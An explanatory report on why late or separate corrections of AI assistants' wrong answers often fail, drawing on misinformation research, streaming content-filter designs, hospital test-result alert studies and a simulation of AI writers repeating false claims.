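# Why users disregard late or separate corrections from AI assistants

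## What late and separate corrections are, and the five steps one must pass

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer most questions within seconds, and some of the answers are wrong. A developer can run a second program, called a checker, that compares each answer with reference material and reports errors. Because checking takes time and users dislike waiting, many designs use asynchronous verification, in which the check runs while the user reads the answer or afterwards. By the time the checker finds an error, the user has already read the wrong answer and may have acted on it.

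Suppose a man who looks after his mother's medicines asks an assistant for the usual starting dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The assistant answers 500 mg twice daily, but the right figure is 100 mg. Forty seconds later, a checker finds the error and a notice appears in a side panel. The wrong answer comes from *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), which used it as a test item in an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Across medical, mathematical and gardening questions, participants rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones, 3.63 against 3.78 on a five-point scale. The man probably won't catch the error by himself, so whether he learns of it depends largely on the notice.

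The notice in the panel is both late and separate. A correction is a signal that an answer was wrong. It is late if it arrives after the user has received the answer, and separate if it appears outside the answer, such as in a notice, a side panel, an inbox or a second tool. A follow-up message in the same chat also counts as separate, though only just. The panel's correction would have been only late if the assistant had gone back after forty seconds and replaced the figure inside its own answer, and only separate if the panel had lit up at the same instant as the answer. The two problems need different remedies, since a faster checker doesn't help if nobody looks at the panel.

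### Two delays under one name

The correction delay is the time between the wrong answer and its correction, here forty seconds. The retention interval is the time from the correction until someone measures its effect. If the man reads the panel at once and fills his mother's pill box the next morning, the retention interval that matters to her is one night.

Studies often use "delay" for both the time before a correction is given and the time after it. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that corrections worked less well when they came long after the misinformation. In *You don't have to tell a story!*, a set of experiments on how to word corrections, "delay" means the retention interval, the time between the correction and the test, and corrections lost some of their effect over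 it. Summarizing both results as "delay weakens corrections" confuses when to send a correction with how long its effect lasts.

Correction delay and retention interval can differ greatly within a single study. *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) showed people a "true" or "false" tag before, during or just after each headline and collected the main ratings a week later, so the correction delay was seconds at most and the retention interval was seven days. *Correcting Misinformation in News Stories* (Rich and Zaragoza, 2020) examined both intervals. Whether the correction came minutes or two days after the error made no detectable difference, which is hard to reconcile with Walter and Tukachinsky's pooled result. But belief in the error rose again over the two days after the correction, even though participants still remembered having read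 the correction.

All of this comes from research on misinformation, mostly with news items, and applies only partly to AI assistants. People who read a headline in an experiment rarely have to act on it before the correction comes, whereas the man with the pill box has tablets to count out. A forty-second delay is too short to affect his memory, but it may give him enough time to count them.

### Five steps and their product

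To work, the notice must arrive before he uses the figure (in time). He must see and read it (seen), and believe it over the answer he already has (accepted). He must then replace 500 mg with 100 mg and update whatever he based on the wrong figure, including the number of boxes he planned to order (revised). Finally, he must use the new figure the next time he needs it (retained).

Accepting and revising are separate steps because people keep using a claim in their reasoning after it has been corrected, even when they demonstrably remember the correction. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes this continued influence effect. Retention is also a separate step because corrections wear off. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* reports two experiments with 6,983 people in which the effects of fact-checks had largely faded within two weeks.

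If a correction works only when all five things happen, the chance that it works is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(works) = P(in time) × P(seen, given in time) × P(accepted, given in time and seen) × P(revised, given the first three) × P(retained, given the first four)

The table puts invented numbers into this formula. They are illustrative and estimate nothing.

| Step | Illustrative chance, given the steps before it | Product if this step alone were perfect |
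|---|---|---|
| In time | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| Seen | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Accepted | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| Revised | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Retained | 0.8 | 0.13 |

The product of the five steps, 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, is about 0.10. Although no single step looks disastrous, about nine in ten corrections fail. Making every correction visible would double the figure to about 0.20, while perfect memory would raise it only to 0.13.

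The overall success rate also can't exceed the rate at the weakest step, because it is the product of the rates at every step. If half of all users never see the notice, at most half can be successfully corrected, even with flawless timing and wording. Research on workplace safety warnings had already reached the same view. In their review *A Communication--Human Information Processing (C--HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace*, Conzola and Wogalter (2001) traced a message from its source through attention, comprehension, beliefs and motivation to behaviour, and noted that a bottleneck at any stage can stop the rest.

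The doubling from 0.10 to 0.20 assumes that the later chances stay the same when the earlier one rises, which could easily be wrong. A more prominent notice reaches additional people who were not looking for it, and they may be harder to convince. If they accept the correction only 30% of the time, while the others still accept it 60% of the time, the product rises only to 0.15.

Conditioning is also easy to overlook in real data. *When Visibility Outpaces Verification* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) measured how long it took for someone to request or offer evidence in Reddit threads about AI agents. In one community, this happened within an hour in 27% of the most popular threads and 72% of the rest. Both percentages exclude threads where nobody ever requested or offered evidence, so the share of all threads checked within an hour was lower. The study provides evidence only about timing, since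 it did not measure what readers believed.

The multiplication holds for any five events, whether or not they are independent, but it is doubtful that a correction needs all five. Cranor, in *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, built a similar sequence for computer security warnings and cautioned that people skip some steps and repeat others. Psychologists who study persuasion once assumed a sequence of exposure, attention, comprehension, learning and retention, but *Psychological processes underlying persuasion* describes how people can learn a message without changing their attitude, and can change their attitude without learning the message. The man might glimpse a red icon, read nothing, and phone a pharmacist, in which case the correction would have worked without his accepting the figure in it.

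Lateness is also usually a matter of degree. Labetalol is taken twice a day, so a notice that arrives after the morning dose can still prevent the evening one. The last step doesn't apply to decisions that nobody will repeat. The product is more useful for finding the weak step than for forecasting a success rate.

### Four outcomes that need not move together

The success of a correction can be judged by at least four outcomes: whether the user still believes the claim, whether they still trust the assistant, what they decided, and whether they keep using the assistant. Studies usually measure one or two of these outcomes, and a result on one is weak evidence about the others.

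*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which 120 people chatted with a friendly bot called Drew, which made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the session, Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot corrected the claim. Belief in it fell by 2.6 to 3.0 points on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between the three sources, though groups of 40 could be too small to reveal a modest one. Trust in Drew did differ, which a developer who measured only belief would miss. People who heard the correction from Drew rated its trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7, compared with 4.79 and 4.76 in the other two groups.

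Trust can also vary widely in a study where participants make no decision. When Warren and colleagues revealed whether the chatbot's answer had been right, trust was nearly two standard deviations higher among people who learned that it was right than among those who learned that it was wrong. These participants judged a screenshot and said how likely they were to use such a chatbot, but none had a dose to give. *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation* (Coppock, Gross and colleagues, 2022) reports eight experiments during the 2020 American election, in which political fact-checks reliably made people's factual beliefs more accurate but hardly changed their attitudes. Attitudes to politicians are more entrenched than a belief about a dose, so the gap between beliefs and attitudes may well be smaller for AI answers, but the experiments show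 that correcting a factual belief need not change anything that depends on it.

People's continued use of an AI model depends on more than trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of people's experience with AI models' fabricated or false answers, 31% of participants described a significant loss of trust, but only two participants said they had cut back their use. Part of that gap exists because some participants seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example, and so had no time to change their habits. Still, students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) also doubted the AI's competence and relied on it heavily anyway, more for social reasons than for its accuracy.

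A correction that comes too late for one decision can still help with the next. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted how often they took an assistant's advice based on how good it was, but they needed feedback on the true answers to do so. Late corrections are one of the few ways an ordinary user would get such feedback.

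### When ignoring a correction is reasonable

A user who reads the notice and carries on has made a judgement, unlike one who never saw the panel. That judgement may be sound, because checkers make mistakes too. The key measure is the positive predictive value, the share of warnings that turn out to be right. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 160 cases flagged by a checker of medical answers. Of these, 59 (37%) were real fabrications by the answering model, and at least 58 were the checker's own errors. In 15 of those errors, the attempted correction did harm. No user saw the flags, because the system rewrote its answers automatically, so these figures measure the quality of the warnings and not how users respond to them.

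Whether a flag that is right 37% of the time deserves attention depends on the stakes. If checking the flag settles the matter, it is worthwhile whenever the harm from an uncaught error would be more than about 2.7 times the effort of checking (1 divided by 0.37). A fivefold overdose of a blood pressure drug easily meets that threshold, since calling a pharmacist takes little effort. The wrong year for a film's release usually doesn't. But people don't always decide flag by flag. After many false or trivial warnings, they respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue. People who reasonably learned to ignore flags about film dates may then ignore flags about doses too.

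### Where the evidence comes from

Few studies have followed a late correction of an AI answer through even three of the five steps, so most of the evidence comes from neighbouring fields. Research on hospital alerts and computer security warnings covers whether people see a warning and act on it. Misinformation research covers whether they accept a correction, revise their reasoning and remember it. Neither field closely matches the case of the man and his panel. Misinformation experiments usually put the correction in front of participants, as Sen and Lee did, so nearly all of them see it. Hospital staff are trained and may get dozens of alerts in a shift, while a chatbot user may get one correction in a month.

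Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed work on how people handle false AI answers. They found that nearly every study recorded whether the answer swayed the user, but few measured whether the user doubted or checked it, and direct studies in real settings were rare. Sen and Lee list eight earlier studies of correction and trust repair, of which six measured belief, two measured trust and none measured both. According to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), no study before its own one-week follow-up had tested whether a correction made in conversation with an AI still has any effect after days or weeks.

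Companies that run assistants hold enormous numbers of real conversations, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that a chat log records what the user typed next and reveals little about their private beliefs and later decisions. If the man closes the window after forty-five seconds, the log looks the same whether or not he read the panel. An experiment could find out, but it would have to let some notices go unseen, observe what people then did, and return to them days later. Some participants would spend those days believing a wrong answer, which is hard to justify when the answer is a drug dose.

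## Corrections that arrive after the answer has been used

An AI assistant writes its answer a few characters at a time, and most chat applications show the words as the model produces them, which engineers call streaming. OpenAI's service lets developers stream an answer or receive it only once it is complete. Streaming shortens the user's wait, but OpenAI warns that partial answers are harder to evaluate. For example, a checker that judged only the first seven words of "The usual starting dose is 500 mg in one old leaflet, which is wrong" would report an error that the full sentence doesn't make. When a developer asks OpenAI for moderation scores along with an answer, the scores arrive only after the model has finished the text.

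A developer who streams answers must therefore either hold back each passage until it passes a check or show it while the check runs. Microsoft and Amazon sell both options to companies that build assistants on their cloud services.

### Checking before display and checking behind it

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service runs every answer through filters for harmful content. Microsoft's *Content filtering* describes the default mode, in which the service buffers the text one stretch at a time and filters each stretch before the user sees it. If a stretch passes, the service releases it as a block. If it fails, the service withholds it and returns an error. The user sees the answer arrive in blocks, with a slight wait before each, and never sees the text that the filters stopped.

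In asynchronous mode, the service sends each word or word fragment immediately, without buffering, while the filters are still checking the text. It periodically sends the application a message containing only character positions, which show how far the filters have checked and which text a verdict covers. When the filters find a violation, the service sends an error signal and stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees this signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage. In its example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", the song starts to appear, and a later flag for copyrighted text covers positions 65 to 1,056.

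By the time a correction arrives, the user may already have the text on the screen, and only the application can remove it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* therefore recommends the asynchronous mode to developers whose applications can delete text after displaying it, and lists internal programming tools and creative writing as suitable uses. It recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. Microsoft at first restricted the asynchronous mode to approved customers (Microsoft, 2023), but any customer can now switch it on.

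An adult takes about forty seconds to read a thousand characters, or roughly 170 words. The model may write them much faster. At 200 characters a second, an invented but plausible speed, the signal would come within five seconds, and an application that deleted the passage immediately could often do so before the user read it. This helps with a passage far down a long answer but does little for the opening sentence, where assistants tend to put the figure the user asked for.

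Amazon's Bedrock service has a similar pair of modes for its filters, called guardrails. According to Amazon's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default synchronous mode buffers one or more chunks of the answer and scans them before the user gets them. The asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately, scans them in the background, and blocks later chunks once it finds something inappropriate. The chunks already sent stay in place unless the developer writes the application to remove them. The asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information such as a phone number, presumably because masking has to happen before display.

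Developers can also choose how often the check runs. For Bedrock agents, which are assistants that carry out tasks, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval of 50 characters, about eight words. A longer interval means fewer checks, larger chunks and probably better judgements, because each check covers more of the sentence.

In either mode, an answer without a warning may not have passed the filters. If Azure's filters are down or can't finish in time, Microsoft delivers the answer unfiltered and attaches an error message. Unless the developer has programmed the application to look for that message, the user can't tell an answer that passed from an unchecked one.

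### From harmful content to wrong facts

These filters screen for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and copyrighted text, so they would not catch a wrong dose of labetalol. But factual checking has the same timing problem, because text streamed before the check is finished reaches the reader first.

The remedy works less well for factual errors. Cutting off a long violent passage helps because the user never gets the rest, but a factual error can do all its damage in one sentence. "The usual starting dose of labetalol is 500 mg twice daily" is 58 characters long, so a signal that arrives several hundred characters later is too late to stop it and might cut off a useful warning further down. The man with the pill box also needs the correct dose, which deleting the sentence would not give him.

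A factual check also needs something to compare the answer with. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a tool that scores an answer against a reference text supplied by the developer and blocks it if the score falls below a chosen threshold. If the reference text names Tokyo as the capital of Japan, the answer "The capital of Japan is London" scores low. The tool also scores the answer's relevance to the question. Because a single relevant passage makes the whole answer count as relevant, the tool may be unable to mark a streamed answer as irrelevant until the user has all of it.

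Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* comes closer to a full correction. An optional feature rewrites the faulty text, changing "The interest rate is 5%" to 4.5% if the source gives that figure. The tool has a fast mode that returns only a verdict and another that explains what is wrong, and Microsoft recommends the fast one where delay matters. A developer who wants to explain a correction to users will probably have to send it later. Azure's filters can also report the character positions of unsupported text, which would let an application strike out the exact figure instead of putting a notice elsewhere.

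All these tools check whether an answer agrees with a source, rather than whether it is true. AWS treats any information that isn't in the source as ungrounded, even if it is correct, and a source from last year can make a correct answer look wrong. To check the answer to the man's question, someone would have had to load a current drug reference before he asked.

### How quickly a correction loses the race

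The cost of a delay depends on how soon people act. The following model is illustrative, and its one number is invented. Suppose users act on answers at a constant rate, meaning that a person who has not yet acted is equally likely to do so in each coming second, and suppose the average time to action is 60 seconds. The chance that a user has still not acted after d seconds is then

P(in time) = e^(−d/60)

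where e is about 2.718. This is the first factor in the product of the five steps.

| Correction delay | Chance that the correction precedes use |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.85 |
| 40 seconds | 0.51 |
| 60 seconds | 0.37 |
| 300 seconds | under 0.01 |

The labetalol correction, which arrives after 40 seconds, has about an even chance of reaching the user in time. That chance falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then levels off, so the benefit of paying for a faster checker depends on the current delay. Cutting the delay from 60 seconds to 10 reaches nearly half of all users who would otherwise have acted too soon. Cutting it from 300 to 250 also saves 50 seconds but reaches fewer than one user in a hundred.

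The weakest assumption is that users act at a constant rate. Nobody acts on an answer before reading it, so very fast corrections should arrive in time more often than the table shows. If every user spent 15 seconds reading and then acted at a constant rate, with the same overall average of 60 seconds, a correction at 10 seconds would always be in time. Users also differ in how quickly they act. Suppose half of them act after 10 seconds on average and the other half after 110, again averaging 60 overall. A correction after 60 seconds then precedes use in 29% of cases instead of 37%, because nearly all of the quick half have already acted. A correction after 300 seconds still precedes use in about 3% of cases, several times as many as in the simple model.

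The model fails more seriously when the user can undo the act. The man who has counted out tablets can put them back in the bottle, and a user who has ordered too many boxes can usually cancel the order. In such cases, a correction is in time if it arrives before the act becomes irreversible. If that takes an hour on average, a correction after five minutes is in time in 92% of cases, compared with less than 1% in the table. Swallowing a tablet can't be undone, but a correction can still prompt a call to a doctor. A checker that is fast enough for a draft email may therefore be too slow for an agent that sends the email itself.

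### Test results that come back after the patient has gone

Hospitals have the same problem over days instead of seconds. A doctor takes a blood sample, treats the patient on a best guess and sends them home before the laboratory reports the result. *Critical Test Result Recall Supporting System (CTR RSS) Improves Follow-Up among Patients* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) covers critical results, which call for immediate treatment, at a large hospital in Taiwan. In the second half of 2019, 443 such results arrived after the patient had left. Blood cultures, which need time to grow, made up 69% of them.

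The hospital's audit found that doctors acknowledged every critical result within 30 minutes, but only 58.5% of the patients who had already left came back within seven days. The notification did not show that the patient had gone home or include a phone number, and nobody was clearly responsible for calling.

In January 2020 the hospital added contact details to the notification, made named staff responsible for recalling patients, and let patients look up their results on a phone. Over the next 16 months, 88.8% of 1,039 patients returned within a week, and the average time to return fell from 10.9 days to 6.2. Deaths within 48 hours fell from 8.0% to 1.9%. Chang and colleagues compared two periods without a control group, and the pandemic began during the second, so the recall system may not account for the whole change. Some of the patients who stayed away had no need to return. For example,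 high potassium is an emergency in most people but can be an expected finding in someone with chronic kidney disease.

The improvement is hard to explain with the time-to-use model, in which a correction that arrives after discharge has failed. The laboratory was no faster in 2020, but the hospital had become better at finding patients after discharge and changing what happened next. That is possible when the harm is still unfolding and someone knows where the patient lives. A chat assistant often has neither advantage. A user who has closed the window may not return for days, and sending a message to an inbox has its own difficulties.

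Most late results also turn out not to matter. In earlier research that Chang and colleagues cite, 41% of patients left hospital before all their results were final, but only 9.4% of the pending results could have changed their treatment. A doctor who followed up on every pending result would usually find nothing to do.

An amended X-ray report is a closer match for a corrected answer than a pending test is, because a doctor waiting for a test usually knows that a result is coming and has not been told anything false. *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures* (Wright, Lennox and colleagues, 2020) describes cases in which a radiologist revises a first reading after treatment has begun, and the amended report does not reach the treating doctor. Clinicians interviewed for the study said there was no consistent approach to whether the doctor who ordered the scan, the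 radiologist or the family doctor should follow up. The sample was only five people, but the same confusion is easy to recognize in software, where one company may supply the model, another the checker and a third the application.

Wright and colleagues also reviewed bedside tests, such as ultrasound for a suspected fracture, which give a result while the patient is still in the room. Similarly, a synchronous filter finishes before the user sees the text. But bedside tests can be less conclusive than laboratory tests, and a quick factual check may have the same weakness.

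### Late checks in public

On social media, a correction can come too late to stop readers from sharing a post as well as from acting on it. In Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers write corrections to posts, a note becomes public only after enough contributors who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful, which commonly takes many hours. Chuai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?*, found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts after the system was introduced. They suggested that notes may come too late for the early stage, when posts spread fastest. In a hypothetical case where the rate of sharing halves every six hours and a note appears after 18, seven eighths of the sharing has already happened, so even a note that stopped all further sharing could prevent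 only the last eighth.

A similar delay appears in the Reddit threads about AI agents that Shi and DiFranzo collected in January and early February 2026. In r/moltbook, a forum for speculation about agents, someone first asked for or offered evidence after a median of 4.2 hours in the most popular quarter of threads and 20 minutes in the rest. This happened in 33% of the popular threads and 16% of the others. Popular threads were therefore checked more often, but later, whereas the study's abstract describes checks in them as "significantly delayed or entirely absent".

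The data can't show that popularity delays checking, because Shi and DiFranzo measured each thread's score at the end of the period, and a thread that stays active for a day has more time to collect both votes and late comments. A score of only six was enough to put a thread in the "popular" group. The keyword search for checks also counted any comment containing a link. In r/openclaw, a more technical forum, the median delay was 0.00 hours in both groups, which after rounding means under about 18 seconds. Few people can read a post and answer it that fast, so some of these "checks" were probably automatic replies. At most, the lesson for AI assistants is that a check can become more likely and still come later.

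### Copies that the correction never reaches

Sharing creates a further difficulty, because a correction attached to the original answer doesn't reach copies of it. Suppose the man pastes the labetalol answer into a message to his sister, who also fills the pill box. The correction notice appears in his side panel but not in hers. In the model, time is counted separately for each copy, and some copies never receive a correction.

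Other AI models may also read the copies and write new text from them. Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated this with small communities of AI writers. In each of five rounds, two writers wrote short articles about a disputed fact from a packet of twelve items, six of which gave a false version and two the true one. From the third round on, one set of communities received their own previous articles as two of the twelve items, while a matched set received more outside material instead. The experiment covered twelve facts and four models.

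By the last round, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim when writers reused earlier articles, compared with 85 of 96 when they did not. Articles that endorsed the claim fell from 22 to 14. The writers had become more cautious but still passed the error on, typically as something other people reported. Six of the seven additional articles came from one model, Kimi-K2.6, so the increase may reflect that model more than reuse in general. The fall in endorsement was also uneven across the four models, and DeepSeek's endorsements rose.

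Liu then tried removing the error from the earlier articles by replacing the false detail with a vague phrase wherever an article mentioned it without endorsing or rejecting it. For example, one article reported that most community posts placed a NASA briefing in Houston, and gave Washington as the alternative. The edited version said only that most posts placed it "in one location", but a model that received this version still wrote that most posts placed the event in Houston. Across the twelve facts, the false claim appeared without a rejection in 36 of 48 new articles after the edits, and in 35 or 36 of 48 without them.

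The writers could recover the detail because the rest of the packet still contained it, with three false accounts for every true one. The edits also changed fewer than half of the earlier articles. The experiment therefore tested deletion from some copies while many others remained, a hard but realistic test for a claim already in circulation. It did not test giving writers an explicit correction, and no human readers took part. A wrong dose that one assistant invented for one user would have far fewer copies, so deleting them might work much better.

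Copies inside a single company's software should be easier to trace. Some AI agents save facts in a shared memory, and AWS warns that if one of those facts is invented, every agent that later reads it will treat it as true. It advises developers to check facts before saving them, to quarantine the affected entries when they learn of an error, and to notify the agents that depend on those entries. To notify them, a developer needs a record of which agents read the entry before the correction arrived. No such record exists for the message to the man's sister, so she will learn of the error only if he reads the notice and remembers to tell her.

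## Corrections that are sent but not seen

By the time a correction appears in a side panel, the user has little reason to look there. Once the man with the pill box has a number, he turns to the tablets. The answer he read still looks the same, and he may not know that a check was running.

Having an answer also makes people feel sure, whether or not it is right. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025) gave 22 people four yes-or-no health questions and a screen with web search on one side and a chatbot on the other. The participants answered each question before and after looking it up, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

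| Question | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? | 64% | 36% | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Do sealants prevent tooth decay? | 77% | 100% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? | 55% | 95% | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Does traction help low back pain? | 59% | 14% | 2.1 | 5.5 |

On the questions about antioxidants and traction, people did worse after searching, yet their confidence rose more than on the other two questions. The figures combine people who used the chatbot, web search or both, so the false confidence didn't come from chat alone. Someone whose confidence has just risen from near-guessing to 5 out of 7 is unlikely to look for a correction.

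### How an abnormal result reaches a doctor

Some of the most detailed records of unseen notices come from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Its software sends abnormal test results to doctors' electronic inboxes and logs whether anyone opens them. Each result is a separate notice that ought to change what the doctor does, although, like the late results in Taiwan, it usually doesn't correct anything the doctor was told.

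Singh, Arora and colleagues (2007), in *Communication Outcomes of Critical Imaging Results in a Computerized Notification System*, tracked alerts about worrying scans at a VA medical centre in Houston. A radiologist who sees something worrying on a scan adds a code to the report, such as the code for a suspected new cancer. An alert then appears in a window that opens when the doctor logs in and whenever the doctor switches between patients' records. Clicking on the alert opens the report, and the system records the click as an acknowledgement. The doctor can also bypass the window.

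Over twelve weeks in 2006, the software sent 1,017 alerts. Doctors failed to open 368 of them (36%), not counting alerts for patients who had since entered hospital. The researchers then read the patients' records and telephoned doctors where the records showed no response. In 293 of the 368 cases, someone had acted on the result without clicking on the alert. Some doctors had responded on their own, and others when the patient came back for a visit. Only 45 results (4% of all alerts) had been lost, so counting unopened alerts overstated the number of lost results about eightfold.

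With a chatbot, an unopened notice is probably a more reliable sign that the user doesn't know of the error, because the user has fewer other ways to learn of it. The man might still find out from the leaflet in the labetalol box, though.

Logs can also mislead in the opposite direction, because people may open a notice without acting on it. *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, a later study at the same centre by Singh, Thomas and colleagues, tracked 1,196 imaging alerts from November 2007 to June 2008. After two weeks, 18.1% remained unopened. After four weeks, 92 results (7.7%) had received no follow-up, such as a further test or a call to the patient. The rate was 7.3% for opened alerts and 9.7% for unopened ones, a difference small enough to be chance. By these percentages, somebody had opened about 71 of the 92 alerts that received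 no follow-up. Of the 92 tests, 26 eventually led to a new diagnosis, including 11 cancers.

The comparison understates the value of reading an alert, because many doctors who left one unopened had learned of the result another way. Still, a developer who counted opened notices as successful corrections would miss most of these failures.

National figures look worse. Rajan, Sarvepalli and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results*, searched VA records from 2006 to 2019 for abnormal results that lacked an expected next step, such as a referral after a positive stool test. On average across clinics and hospitals, their software flagged between 25% and 56% of results, depending on the test. In earlier checks, only 56% to 82% of such flags were right, and a referral can be missing for reasons other than an unread notice. But even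 if only 56% of flags were right, the lowest average, 25%, would mean that about 14% of results lacked timely follow-up, nearly twice the Houston figure.

### Why notices go unread or unanswered

In *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays* (2020), Powell, Sittig and colleagues reviewed 88 VA investigations of late diagnoses in which computer systems played a part. In 34 of them, the software had sent a notice and nobody had acted on it. Overload contributed to 20 cases, a lack of cover for absent staff to 18 and unclear responsibility to 11, and a case could have several causes. Hospitals investigate only what has gone wrong, so these counts help explain failures but can't show how common they are.

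Doctors complain most about volume. *“Information Overload” Cited for Missed Test Results in EHRs* (2013), a news item from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, reports on a survey of 2,590 VA practitioners, who received an average of 63 electronic test notifications a day. Nearly 70% received more than they could manage effectively, and 30% said they had missed results and that this had contributed to delayed care.

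Hysong, Sawhney and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, held focus groups with 44 staff at two VA sites. One doctor estimated two to three minutes per alert and sixty to seventy alerts a day, which comes to between two and three and a half hours on top of seeing patients. Many alerts had nothing to do with test results, such as notes between other staff about whether a patient had transport to an appointment. The software had tools for managing alerts, but one doctor had worked at the VA for eight years before discovering how to sort them by patient.

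A correction sent to an email inbox or a phone's notification list arrives among everything else there, so the total number of messages matters more than the number of corrections.

Sending a notice to a second person doesn't necessarily help. When someone other than a patient's regular doctor ordered a scan, the VA software alerted both of them, and either could clear the alert by opening it. In the 2007–08 study, these double alerts had about twice the odds of remaining unopened and of receiving no follow-up. Singh and colleagues suggest that each doctor may have assumed the other would act, and seven of the doctors they telephoned volunteered that the result was someone else's responsibility. But double alerts went out only when two people already shared the patient's care, so the sharing itself may account for some of the effect.

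Confusion over who should follow up test results extends beyond the VA. *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* (2026) is a survey of children's doctors about results that arrive after a patient has left hospital. Only 12% of hospital specialists and 8% of trainees said it was always or often clear who should follow up. A team that shares an AI assistant could also be unsure who should act on a correction if one member asks the question, another uses the answer and both receive the correction.

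A simpler cause is that the recipient is away. Powell and colleagues describe biopsy results that went to a doctor on maternity leave and scan results that went to a trainee who had finished the placement and left. Another doctor, who was covering for a colleague, received more than 200 notices in a day and missed an abnormal result. In *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays*, Wahls and Cram (2007) asked 106 VA primary care staff to rate nine possible remedies. A standard procedure for handing over results during absences was rated highest, by a very small margin. A chatbot user who has closed the window is also absent, and has no colleague to receive the correction instead.

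Some of the cases that Powell and colleagues describe are especially similar to a corrected AI answer. One clinician received a note asking for a correction to an order and signed off the note without making the correction. In other cases, staff missed additions to radiology reports and clinic notes because the new text was at the bottom of the screen. A reader who stops at the first paragraph will not see such an addition, even though it is in the right document. Users may likewise miss a correction that a chatbot adds to the end of a long answer.

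### When the notice never arrives

Developers can also blame users for ignoring a notice that the software never delivered. In *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*, Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009) investigated why doctors at the Houston centre often failed to respond to positive stool tests, a possible sign of bowel cancer. Patients returned their test cards to the laboratory, where staff often couldn't tell which doctor had requested the test. The staff entered a laboratory employee as the requester and relied on the software to alert the patient's regular doctor as well, but a wrong setting blocked those alerts.

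More than a third of positive results therefore went only to the laboratory. Before the repair, 29.9% of these misdirected results received no timely follow-up, compared with 4.5% of the others. The hospital corrected the setting in November 2008, and the figure immediately fell to 5.4% and stayed low for the four months the researchers tracked. Better wording or a brighter icon would not have helped, because the doctors had no notice to read.

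Efforts to change how staff work have had less success. In *A Virtual Breakthrough Series Collaborative for Missed Test Results*, Zubkoff, Zimolzak and colleagues (2024) coached teams at 11 VA medical centres to find and reduce missed test results that suggested bowel or lung cancer. The centres started at randomly assigned times so that the researchers could separate the effect of the coaching from general trends. Follow-up rates changed by less than one percentage point for either cancer, although the true effect could have been a gain or loss of about five points.

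The teams chose their own remedies. Ten centres gave patients better access to their results and six tried to reduce notification fatigue, but none set aside time for doctors to review results and act on them. Doctors in the focus groups had complained most about having too many alerts and no time for them, so the trial may be better evidence about the remedies the teams picked than about whether the problem can be fixed.

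The results of a much larger reform are not very encouraging either. Between 2010 and 2012, the VA spent about $2 billion reorganising primary care into coordinated teams. Rajan and colleagues found that the share of missed results was lower for most tests in those years, but most of the gains later faded. For stool tests, the share had already fallen by 20 percentage points between 2006 and 2009, before the reform began, so the reform did not cause that drop.

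### Warnings that block and warnings that wait

A separate correction can interrupt what the user is doing or wait until the user comes to it. In hospital software, as Hysong and colleagues explain, a warning about two drugs that interact badly interrupts a doctor who is entering a prescription, while a test result waits in the inbox. Interrupting warnings are much harder to overlook, though doctors still override many of them. The VA's alert window falls in between, since it opens in front of the doctor, who can keep working without dealing with it.

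A telephone call is harder to overlook. In the 2007–08 study, the odds that a result got no follow-up were about one eighth as high when the radiologist also spoke to a doctor. But radiologists mostly called about life-threatening findings, which doctors would have hurried to treat anyway.

The results of the researchers' own calls are more informative. The researchers phoned doctors about test results that had gone without follow-up for four weeks, told them what was outstanding and encouraged them to act. A week later, the doctors had taken appropriate action in 46 of the 92 cases. There was no comparison group, and doctors may give unusual weight to a call from a research team. Still, one call was enough in half the cases, although an inbox alert had not prompted follow-up in the previous four weeks.

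Blocking only works if the user is acting through the software that shows the warning. A hospital system can hold up a prescription because the doctor is typing it into that system, and an AI agent that is about to order labetalol can pause until the user has read a correction. But software can't block the man counting tablets at his kitchen table from taking them. Unless his phone makes a noise, the next chance to show him the correction is when he types another question.

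The timing of an interruption also matters. In *A Pilot Study of Integrated Digital Tools at a School-Based Health Center* (2025), a digital health tool sent its alerts by email, outside the clinic's record system. Staff usually read them at the end of the day, too late to change the visit. One nurse explained that "by that time we already move on to the next patient".

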